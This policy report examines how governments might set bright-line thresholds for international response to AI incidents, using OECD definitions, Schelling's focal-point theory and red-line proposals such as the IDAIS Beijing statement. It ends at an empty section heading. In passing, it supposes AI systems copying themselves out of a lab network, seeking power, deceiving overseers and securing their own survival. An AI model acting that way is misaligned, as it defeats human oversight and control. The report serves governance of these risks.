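# Bright-Line Thresholds for AI Incidents That Should Trigger an International Response

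## What a threshold for international response is

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. Neither government has published a definition of the incidents the channel is for.

A threshold for international response is a point that states agree on beforehand, at which trouble with an AI system in one country calls for some step by others, such as a phone call or a trade ban. National authorities can deal with most such trouble alone. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, describe three situations in which they cannot: harm has already reached several countries, containing it takes action in a country other than the one where it began, or permanent damage in one country has consequences for others that depend on it. On this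 account, severity does not make an event international. A minor fault may need an international response if it is spreading through a model that companies on every continent have built into their products, even though a country may be able to handle a serious accident by itself. Nuclear law already works roughly this way. Under a 1986 convention adopted five months after the Chernobyl accident, states must report an accident whose radiological consequences could cross a border, even if its effects at home are mild.

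### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Anyone setting a threshold must first decide which events it could cover. The closest thing to a shared vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written after a review of more than 30 frameworks and laws, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but was stopped or failed by luck, is therefore a hazard and not an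 incident.

Perset and Aranda also define a serious incident, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and a disaster, which may exceed a society's capacity to cope. They add that each jurisdiction may define seriousness differently. That flexibility is sensible in a vocabulary meant for many countries' statistics, but it would be a poor feature of a threshold shared by two rivals.

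The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection of such cases, uses a different boundary. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), count an alleged harm or near harm as an incident. For an event to be a near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the outcome. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this condition, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't. Similarly, an AI agent's attempt to copy itself out of a laboratory's network would seem to qualify if an engineer happened to notice and shut the agent down. It probably would not qualify if a safeguard built into the system blocked it, though a foreign government would want to hear about both cases.

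The OECD runs its own monitor, and incidents and hazards are hard to tell apart there too. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models classify each news report as one or the other, and an event takes the label given to most of its articles. An event first filed as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. This method is good enough for spotting trends, but no government would want to break off trade because of a label assigned this way.

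Specialists disagree about the boundary as well. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* describes a December 2025 meeting in London where 36 experts found that some definitions centre on proven damage and others on concern, including near misses. Narrow definitions miss early warnings, while broad ones bring in too many irrelevant reports. The experts also found disagreement over whether to include deliberate misuse alongside malfunction, and whether diffuse effects such as mass job losses count at all. The question of diffuse effects is the easiest to settle for a threshold between states. They fall outside it because a labour-market trend is not a specific event that one state could report to another over a hotline.

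For international purposes, it is useful to define an AI incident slightly more widely than the OECD does, as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or breaks a legal or security boundary. Including broken boundaries ensures that the definition covers the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Nobody is hurt on the day of the theft, and whether the OECD's definition covers it depends on how broadly one reads "harm to property". But weight theft is one of the events that other governments would most want to know about early.

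### Red lines, bright lines and standards

A red line is a limit that parties declare nobody may cross, whether or not they have decided in advance what happens if somebody does. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes forbidden uses from forbidden behaviours. Mass surveillance of public spaces is a forbidden use, and the ban applies to the people who deploy the system. Helping someone make a biological weapon is a forbidden behaviour, and the developer must build the system to refuse such requests from anyone. An agreement can easily set both kinds of limit without setting a threshold for response, which concerns what other states do after a limit is crossed.

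A bright-line threshold is a limit worded so that observation can settle whether someone has crossed it, without any judgement of how serious the event is. A standard, such as "report serious incidents", requires judgement in each case. Lawyers have long debated the two forms, usually with driving as the example. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the 65-mile-an-hour speed limit as an example of a rule. A radar gun can show whether a driver has broken that limit, but not whether the driver has met the standard "drive safely". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone applies it to what a driver did.

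A speed limit unavoidably produces two kinds of mistake. A driver who does 70 on an empty road in clear weather gets a ticket despite endangering nobody, which is a false alarm. A driver who does 60 in thick fog gets no ticket, which is a missed case. Changing the limit reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A rule that said only "drive safely" could in principle spare the first driver and catch the second, but drivers could not be sure beforehand what it permits, they and the police would disagree, and a court might need months to decide between them. Two governments in a crisis have little time and usually no court, so their disagreement may go unresolved. Gomez and colleagues warn that thresholds copied from legal language, such as the EU's phrase about infringing obligations that protect fundamental rights, may be impractical to apply under time pressure, and they recommend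 working out measurable substitutes before an incident occurs.

Bright lines are not always better than standards. Writing a precise rule takes effort, which is most worthwhile when cases are many and alike, as speeding cases are. Grave AI incidents are likely to be few and unlike one another, so a drafter who tries to describe them in advance will miss some. This is a good reason to use a standard, but the problem is who applies it. The government with the best view of an incident will often be the one with the most to lose from calling it serious, and a vague word lets that government keep quiet without openly breaking its promise.

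Many red lines are not bright. The essay on red lines contrasts an AI system copying itself without human approval, which involves identifiable actions, with one seeking power. It is unclear, for example, whether a system is seeking power when it asks for more computing capacity to finish a task its user set. The essay tries a tighter wording, an action that leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals", but deciding what counts as "substantially" greater takes judgment, which makes the rule a standard again rather than a bright line.

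Drafters can also combine the two forms. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on cross-border disease, four diseases are always notifiable: smallpox, wild-type poliovirus, new subtypes of human influenza, and SARS. For any other outbreak, national officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it is likely to spread across borders, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must report the event within 24 hours of the assessment. The list is a bright line, and the questions add a standard with a counting rule to cover outbreaks that the drafters of the list did not foresee.

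### The three choices in any threshold

Whoever drafts a threshold has to choose what to measure, who may declare that someone has crossed it, and what follows.

A threshold can be based on what an AI system can do, what has happened, or how much damage it did. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which California law defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many also concern CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. Suppose a frontier model could give expert help with a biological weapon. A capability threshold would trip when tests revealed that ability, before anyone had used it. An event trigger, a listed type of event that calls for a response even if no harm has been shown, would trip when a thief copied the model's weights. A damage threshold would trip when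 enough people had fallen ill or died. At each later stage, governments would have more certainty but less time to respond. The same is largely true of loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside its developer's or operator's ability to direct or stop it, except that waiting for damage there may mean waiting until nobody can intervene.

The power to declare that a threshold has been crossed could lie with the developer, the government of the country where the developer is based, the government of the country that suffers the harm, an international body, or each state for itself. The choice depends partly on what the threshold measures. A company can tell that its weights have been stolen but, as Gomez and colleagues stress, it cannot confirm the harm that follows elsewhere. A health ministry can count the sick but may not know that a model was involved. A threshold based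 on deaths therefore leaves the declaration mostly to the victims' governments, while one based on theft leaves it to a company or the state that supervises it. Under the health regulations, officials of the country where the outbreak occurs make the assessment. They are the first to know, but their country is also the one that stands to lose from travel bans.

Crossing a threshold may trigger a response automatically or only after a further decision. It may also lead to little action, which is a common weakness of declared limits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides reporting systems into seven dimensions, with a view to designing one for the United States. Three of these correspond fairly closely to the three choices here: how far the risk has materialised, who sends and receives reports, and what happens after a report arrives. Another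 is enforcement. Within a country, a regulator can fine a company that fails to report, but there is seldom anyone who can penalise a state for the same failure.

### The range of responses

An international response is any step that states have agreed to take after an incident. In rising order of cost and intrusion, the steps are these:

1. Notification: one government tells others that something has happened.
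2. Consultation: governments compare what they know and discuss what to do.
3. Joint investigation: experts from several countries examine the system, its logs and its effects together.
4. Assistance: states lend specialists, computing resources or emergency supplies to a country that cannot cope alone.
5. Restrictions: governments limit the use of a model, or access to the chips and services that run it.
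6. Sanctions: governments penalise a state or company that they hold responsible.

A low threshold may suit the top of this list and a high one the bottom. Let *p* be the probability that an alarming event is as bad as it looks, *C* the harm from responding when it is not, and *L* the harm from failing to respond when it is. Responding makes sense when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). Suppose a needless notification does 1 unit of harm, in embarrassment and officials' time, and a missed warning does 99. A government should then give notification whenever *p* is above 1%. If wrongful sanctions do as much harm as leaving a real offence unanswered, it should not impose them until guilt is more likely than not. If the wrongly accused state retaliates, the required probability is higher. These numbers are invented, but most realistic ones would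 also give a lower threshold for notification than for sanctions.

Gomez and colleagues point out that defining incidents too broadly may overwhelm the systems meant to respond, and officials who receive a warning every day will stop reading them. Their scheme has two grades above "no action": an alert, which only passes on information or offers help, and an escalation, which mobilises other countries. They class near misses as alerts. The London experts similarly recommend compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses.

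Another reason to keep the steps apart is that a government that expects its own warning to bring sanctions will warn late or not at all. Civil aviation addressed this problem by separating accident investigation from blame and liability, which Gomez and colleagues consider essential to getting enough reports of near misses. In the nuclear field too, the duty to notify does not depend on the seven-level scale that authorities use to describe an accident's severity to the public. An AI agreement might therefore need a separate threshold for each kind of response. But if there are too many levels, officials can argue about which one applies instead of acting. The committee that coordinates the world's humanitarian agencies replaced its three levels of emergency with a single yes-or-no decision in 2018.

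### Four views of where the line belongs

Proposals for AI fall into four groups. Some people would set the threshold at what AI systems can do, or at what anyone may use them for. Others would require a measured amount of damage, as the laws on reportable incidents in California and the European Union largely do. A third group would list certain events, such as the theft of a model's weights, and respond to them before anyone has proved harm. A fourth group would have governments set no threshold and judge each incident individually.

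The disagreement is partly about how governments will behave and partly about evidence. Advocates of fixed lines believe that a government is more likely to act if it has said beforehand what it will act on, while sceptics expect it to ignore the line when acting is inconvenient. Capability thresholds require a measurable proxy for the danger. Any punitive response requires attribution, which means establishing which actor and which system caused the event while the answer still matters. Every view, including the one without a threshold, requires someone who can find out what happened on a private company's servers and whom a rival government would believe.

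## Why governments might settle on a few simple lines

Suppose a company loses control of an AI model that is running on rented computers in two countries. Either government can order a shutdown on its own territory, but the model stops only if both do. If one acts alone, the model keeps running in the other country, and the government that acted has cut off its own businesses for nothing. The two governments may agree completely about the danger and still do nothing, because each is waiting to be sure the other will act.

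Game theorists call this a coordination problem, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and both gain if their choices match. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how people often solve such problems without talking. He was thinking mainly of how nuclear powers might keep a war limited, but his reasoning is also the best theoretical case for bright-line thresholds.

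### Focal points

A focal point is the option that parties expect each other to choose because it stands out. Schelling's example is a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have no agreed meeting place. He knows she will go wherever she expects him to go, so it doesn't help to guess where she would like to wait. Couples in this position usually find each other anyway, because some spot in the store is so obvious that each is sure the other will think of it.

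To see how well this works, Schelling gave a series of puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample of people, who won only if their answers matched.

| Puzzle | Most common answer | People who gave it | Chance of a match by blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 | 50% |
| Tick one of 16 squares in a grid | Upper left | 24 of 41 | 6% |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 | About 1% |
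| Write any positive number | 1 | About two-fifths | Almost nil |
| Name a sum of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 | Almost nil |

Schelling also asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York on a given day if the two had not agreed on a place or hour. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling ran this test in New Haven, Connecticut, and suspected that the location influenced the answer. Different people find different choices obvious, and American and Chinese officials may have fewer of these in common than two people from New Haven.

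An option also has to be the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. Extra detail can also spoil a focal point. When people had to divide a $25 tax between incomes of $100 and $150 without conferring, most chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added facts about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split instead. This result is a concern for anyone drafting an AI threshold, because the natural way to make a threshold fairer is to add criteria.

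### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling's main historical example is poison gas, which Germany and Britain did not use against each other in the Second World War. He regards this as a largely tacit agreement. The two sides might have tried other limits, such as gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these might have been more even-handed. But every version of "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, and an enemy who can see only what the other side does cannot tell which version it is following. "No gas" leaves nothing to work out, and one shell is enough to show that the agreement is over. (Whether outsiders later punished those who broke it is another matter.)

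Schelling extended the argument to nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). If ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, he asks, why not eleven, or a hundred? He also thinks precedent did much to establish the line. The United States fought in Korea without nuclear weapons, and each further year without their use made the line clearer. Schelling argues that if the United States had wanted to be free to use them later, it would have had good reason to use some in Korea even without a military need. The first grave AI incidents may set precedents in a similar way. Governments will find it harder to object to a second theft of a frontier model's weights if they let the first known theft pass without comment.

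The parallel with gas is inexact. "No gas" is a rule about what each army refrains from doing, so its natural limit is zero. AI incidents are too common for "no incidents" to be the line, so drafters have to find another point where one kind of event changes into another. Whether a copy of the weights has left the company is a yes-or-no question, and so is whether a system has obeyed an order to shut down. Deaths offer fewer such points. The first death is one, but it is too low a threshold for most of the responses that governments would want to reserve for a disaster, and no later number differs in kind from the numbers next to it. Round numbers help somewhat. Schelling mentions that the negotiations over national contributions to UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, went through many formulas and ended at a flat one per cent of national product. California's definition of a frontier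 model uses a similarly round number, 10²⁶ operations.

Governments may need focal points even though they can talk to each other, because open bargaining, Schelling argues, has much the same structure as the puzzles. Each side would usually concede something to save the agreement, and each knows this about the other, so either can hope to push the other back from almost any position. A negotiator therefore needs a stopping place that makes sense to both. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent and comes down to 50 can hold firm there, but someone who comes down to 49 looks ready to keep conceding. A 2014 experiment by Isoni and colleagues fits this account. As the American Economic Association describes it, players bargained by computer over disks on a board, and both risked ending up with nothing if they could not settle who got a disk. The position of the disks had no bearing on the rules,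 yet it seemed to skew the bargains when the layout suggested that each player should take the disks on their own side.

### A game of response

In a simple game, a state's best choice depends on what it expects the other state to do. Two states, A and B, learn of an AI incident. Each gains 4 if both respond, loses 3 if it responds alone, and gets 0 if it stands aside. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

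| | B responds | B stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| A responds | 4, 4 | −3, 0 |
| A stands aside | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A thinks B will respond with probability *q*. Responding is then worth 4*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 3 to A, which is positive only if *q* is above 3/7, or about 43%. For the same incident and payoffs, both states respond if each expects the other to, and both stand aside if each expects the other to stand aside.

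Now suppose the two have agreed on a publicly visible line, someone has plainly crossed it, and A puts the chance of B keeping its word at 90%. Responding is then worth 3.3 to A, so A responds. Suppose instead they have agreed to respond to "serious" incidents. B will respond if it judges the incident serious and believes that A does too. If A gives each condition a 60% chance and treats the two as independent, it puts the chance of B responding at 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Responding is then worth −0.48 to A, so A stands aside. B reasons the same way, so neither responds, even if both privately think the incident is serious.

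The second guess causes the problem. If B consulted only its own judgement, 60% would be enough, but with both conditions, each needs a probability of more than about 65%. This result also depends partly on the assumption of independence. In practice, an incident that alarms one government will often alarm the other, and after a catastrophe that everybody could see, a vague standard would probably be good enough. A bright line is most useful for incidents about which reasonable officials could differ, such as a theft of weights that nobody has yet misused.

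The 90% is also an assumption, and a generous one. Even that probability isn't enough if the loss from acting alone is very large. In general, if a government gains *G* from a joint response and loses *K* by acting alone, *q* has to exceed *K*/(*G* + *K*). If *K* in the example rises from 3 to 36, the required probability reaches 90%, and the clear line no longer gives A a reason to act. A government loses very little by sharing a warning alone, but if it imposes sanctions on a large trading partner alone, its loss might well be this large relative to the gain from a joint response.

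### Why a public signal can beat a better private one

A visible line works by creating common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two governments if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Secret intelligence doesn't create it. Suppose that American and Chinese spies separately discover that somebody has copied a frontier model's weights. Both governments know about the theft, but neither knows that the other does, so each may wait. Neither would learn anything new about the theft from a public announcement, but the announcement might get them to act because it would make the theft common knowledge.

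For the same reason, a fairly unreliable public alarm can be more useful than an excellent private report. In a slightly different version of the game, a state that responds gains 4 if the incident is genuine and the other state also responds, and otherwise loses 3. A has a secret report that it considers 95% reliable, but it puts the chance that B will respond at 36%, as before. The chance that both conditions hold is about 34%, so responding has an expected value of about −0.6. If A instead has a public alarm that is right only 80% of the time, but B will respond to it with 90% probability, the chance that both conditions hold is 72% and the expected value of responding is about 2.

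The source of the signal matters little. Schelling's lost couple can rely on a store notice advising separated shoppers to meet at the information booth, whether or not they would have picked the booth themselves. In another of his puzzles, two people had to divide $16 without conferring after a mediator had suggested $11 and $5. All 15 respondents followed the suggestion. One side can even supply the signal alone. If a parachutist remarks, before the plane fails, that in an emergency he would head for the highest hill, the other parachutist will go there too, even if she was about to object. On this reasoning, an international body or a single government could do a good deal to establish a threshold for AI incidents by publishing a clear one before anyone publishes a rival.

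Shared lines can lead governments to disregard their own evidence. A government with good private evidence that a public alarm is false may respond anyway because it expects others to. It may also do nothing about a looming disaster, despite good evidence of it, if no agreed line has been crossed and it expects others not to act. The states then make their mistakes together, and anyone able to fake the public signal can cause such a mistake.

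### When the parties want different lines

Both states in these examples want the same thing, but Schelling also tested puzzles in which the players' interests differed. In one, matching on heads paid the first player $3 and the second $2, while matching on tails paid the reverse. Most players still chose heads (16 of 22 first players and 15 of 22 second players), and Schelling concluded that the disadvantaged player will often accept the obvious option because the two have no other way to coordinate. His figures also suggest that unequal prizes make coordination harder. Players paired at random would match about 58% of the time, compared with about 75% in the version with equal prizes and 50% for a coin toss. The one-dollar difference therefore removed around two-thirds of the focal point's benefit over chance. The sample is too small to measure the drop precisely, but later experiments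 support the same conclusion.

Economists have generally found in experiments that people coordinate well when the prizes are equal. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) reports experiments with pure coordination games, in which players gain by matching and do not care what they match on. *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta, 1994) reports a companion experiment in which the options differed only in their labels, so players could rely only on a shared sense of what stood out.

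Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, then made the prizes slightly unequal. In one game, participants imagined that they and a University of Chicago student each had to choose between two Chicago skyscrapers (instructions in *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*). Players often coordinated on the more salient label when the payoffs were symmetric. When the payoffs were even slightly unequal, the label lost much of its effect and players often failed to match.

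van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, looked for the reason by giving players an incentive to explain their thinking to a partner on their own side. When payoffs were equal, many reasoned as a team and asked which choice would work for both. When payoffs were unequal, they tried to predict the other player by assuming a certain depth of reasoning and going one step further, and they frequently missed each other. Higher stakes do not seem to cure this. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes improved coordination when the prizes were equal and made no difference when they were unequal. That is awkward for anyone who hopes that the sheer gravity of AI risk will bring rivals together, although no laboratory prize comes close to what governments have at stake.

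States with unequal AI industries resemble the players with unequal prizes, because each can find a reasonable threshold that favors its own interests. A government whose companies train frontier models stands to lose most from restrictions on them, and would probably prefer a high damage threshold. A government with no such companies, but whose citizens could be hurt, would probably prefer a lower one. Countries also have different interests in a rule on weight theft. Where the leading developers publish their weights for anyone to download, there is little to steal, so the rule would mainly protect other countries' companies.

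Coordination is also harder when several options are prominent. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) offered players sets of options. When the set was two obscure American presidents, Franklin Pierce and James Buchanan, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, most players chose Tianjin, the odd one out. Players coordinated less readily on the odd one out when some of the options were prominent. Mass-casualty attacks, stolen weights and models that copy themselves are all prominent candidates for an AI threshold, so governments may not settle on the one that differs most clearly from the rest.

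These experiments mostly test whether strangers who cannot talk will choose the same option on the first try. They give good reason to doubt that the United States and China will arrive at a common threshold without negotiating one. They are much weaker evidence about a threshold in an agreement both have already signed, because the agreement gives them a single line to focus on, whatever each side would have preferred.

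Inequality between states can still cause trouble after they sign an agreement, because it affects whether each one responds to an incident. Suppose the state with the larger industry gains only 2 from a joint response and loses 5 if it responds alone, while the other state gains 6 or loses 3. The first needs to be 71% sure that the other will respond, and the second only 33%. If a clear line makes each state 90% sure of the other, both respond. Under the vague standard, which makes each only 36% sure, the second state responds alone and would presumably be slower to act the next time.

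One way to get both sides to sign is to agree on two or three lines, chosen so that each side gives something up under at least one of them. This is a reason to expect a few lines rather than one. But each added line makes the others less distinctive, so the number has to stay small.

### Testing a line for grey areas

A line that everybody recognises is of limited use if a state can get what it wants without crossing it. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats crises as contests in which one state draws red lines and its opponent looks for gaps in them. The opponent then takes what it can by fait accompli, seizing a gain without asking and daring the other side to reverse it. Altman studied declassified documents on the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and collected data on every land grab by fait accompli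 since 1918. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. This figure does not show how likely a state is to exploit any particular gap, because it leaves out the gaps that no state exploited. But Altman also found that such gaps make it easier to gain territory without provoking a war.

He attributes the vulnerability of red lines to four weaknesses, all of them types of grey area. For a threshold on AI incidents, these faults are worth checking for:

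- The line may be arbitrary. Nothing of substance changes where it runs, so a small step across it looks harmless.
- It may be imprecise, so that the parties can disagree about where it runs. Words such as "serious" and "substantially" have this effect.
- It may be incomplete, leaving open another route to the same result. A rule against stealing weights, for example, does not cover a rival that trains a close imitation of the model on its answers.
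- It may be unverifiable, so that other states cannot tell whether anyone has crossed it.

Avoiding all four at once is hard. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, criticises the threshold at which OpenAI has said that self-improving AI would require special safeguards. Outside bodies, including American and British government institutes, test the company's models for dangerous abilities in biology or cyberattack, but the company certifies itself on self-improvement, which makes the threshold close to unverifiable. It is also imprecise, because OpenAI never defines which safeguards would meet its "critical standard". The post suggests halting development once a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a good human researcher two months, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Outsiders could check this threshold, and it is far more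 precise. But it is arbitrary, as the post more or less concedes, because nothing in particular changes between seven weeks and two months.

Arbitrariness is probably the least serious of these faults once governments have signed a text. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is arbitrary, but drivers easily understand it. Arbitrariness is much more damaging for a line that nobody has negotiated, because the parties have no reason to arrive at the same number. A line that others cannot verify is unlikely to work whether or not it was negotiated. If B cannot see that anyone has crossed it, A has no grounds for the 90% estimate, and each must again guess at the other's judgement.

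A threshold can also be unambiguous but come too late. *Can a Red Line be Drawn on Iran?*, from the Israeli security think tank INSS, adds that an effective red line must leave time for preventive action, be known to the other side, and carry consequences serious enough to deter anyone from crossing it.

*When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022) points out that an adversary can ignore even a clearly worded line. Precise wording lets both governments see that someone has crossed it, but each government's confidence that the other will respond has to come largely from the other's past actions.

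## Thresholds set at what AI systems can do or may be used for

People who want the threshold set at capabilities or uses doubt that the world can rely on learning from AI accidents. Most safety rules follow accidents. After a boiler explodes or an airliner crashes, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. This works because the first accident leaves nearly everyone alive to learn from it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments, because with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes." The appeal warns that AI will become harder for humans to control in the coming years, so governments must act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes."

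The argument is strongest for harms that nobody can reverse, such as the release of an engineered pathogen or of model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Experts at a London workshop in December 2025 added that overseers may never get another chance to step in once a system can deceive them and secure its own survival, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. When the potential harm is this serious, even a small chance of it can justify burdensome precautions. If stopping a model needlessly does 1 unit of harm and failing to stop a catastrophe does 10,000, a probability of catastrophe of about 0.01% is enough to justify stopping the model.

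This reasoning needs a limit, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening. It also justifies only some of the bans its supporters want. An AI system that poses as a human may defraud people, but courts can punish the fraud and order repayment afterwards. The case for acting before harm occurs is good for a handful of capabilities, if a test can reveal them in time.

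### The Beijing statement of 2024

The idea took its current form in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western researchers. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. On the second day they presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, who by the organisers' account were enthusiastic. The meeting's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave later campaigns a list to work from, although there were precedents, such as guidelines from 2018 that included a duty to shut down any system that people could no longer control.

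| Red line | What no AI system should do | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist | "similar or greater abilities" (of new systems it creates) |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | "substantially" |
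| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | "serious", "equivalent" |
| Deception | Be able to mislead designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | "consistently" |

The scientists offered the list as "an international coordination mechanism", which is also the purpose Schelling had in mind. Only the ban on self-copying comes close to a bright line. The cyberattack line defines an ability by the damage it would do, so testers would have to estimate the damage from an attack that has not happened. The ban on deception protects the other four, because testers cannot trust their results if a system can fool them.

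Under the statement's enforcement proposals, governments would register models and training runs above certain sizes or capabilities, and a country's access to global markets would depend on its rules passing an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for example by thorough testing or mathematical proof, so a rival government would not have to prove that a model is dangerous. This is attractive for a threshold between states that distrust each other, but it is demanding for developers, because a model's failure to do something in a test is weak evidence that it can't.

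### The Global Call and its deadline

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the Global Call during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025. It lists more than 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award. OpenAI's chief scientist signed, as did the Chinese developer Z.ai and a former head of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The campaign endorses no particular red line, which makes such broad support easier to get.

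It does give examples and, like the essay on the OECD's site, divides them into forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours. The uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion. The behaviours include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and self-replication without human authorisation. One proposed line would ban any system that people cannot switch off immediately if they lose control of it.

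Most of the campaign's behavioural lines ban building or releasing a system *capable* of something, so they are capability thresholds. Bans on use can also take effect before any harm. A government that gives an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons crosses the line immediately, even if the system never launches one. Testers can look for a capability in a laboratory, but evidence of a forbidden use is mainly in the files of whoever is doing it.

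The signatories asked for an agreement to be operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Even if every step had succeeded, the campaign's own plan would at most have started treaty negotiations by then. States might endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and help define verifiable ones at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December, a General Assembly resolution could invite negotiations, or a group of willing ministers could open them.

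As of early December 2026, governments have no such agreement, although more of them are asking for one. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called in September for common safety limits and independent verification. Two weeks later, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) says this body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. In November, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed a common responsibility for safe AI but set no common limits on risk. Later that month,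 the UN Secretary-General was still urging countries to establish safeguards within a year, which would be by late 2027 (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

The campaign reports more progress on subject matter. It held six workshops in five countries, with officials from Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and elsewhere, and says that the same six domains came up independently each time:

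- help with CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

"Independently" is probably too strong, since the campaign had already published examples in most of these domains. The Future Society's record of the London workshop also has a somewhat different list, which includes human rights and justice as well as AI control of critical infrastructure. According to that record, the specific lines discussed there did not have full consensus. Agreement on domains still helps drafters decide which areas to consider, but it leaves open questions such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

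### What American and Chinese security experts proposed

In September 2026 two participants in a long-running unofficial US-China dialogue suggested narrower lines, all concerning military use. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American view by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and a Chinese view by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding independently on the use of nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful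 human control", so that the two governments cannot use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

Both are worried about how quickly AI could escalate a conflict. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Jiang therefore proposes a military hotline on which a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

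These lines have a precedent. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a country under cyberattack can't tell from the intrusion who decided on it. Even if a person approved the attack, the London experts doubted that outsiders could distinguish real review from rubber-stamping. The victim would largely have to rely on what the attacker said, perhaps over the hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University is sceptical that this would work. In February 2023 Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon, and she argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

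### How a company turns a capability into a test result

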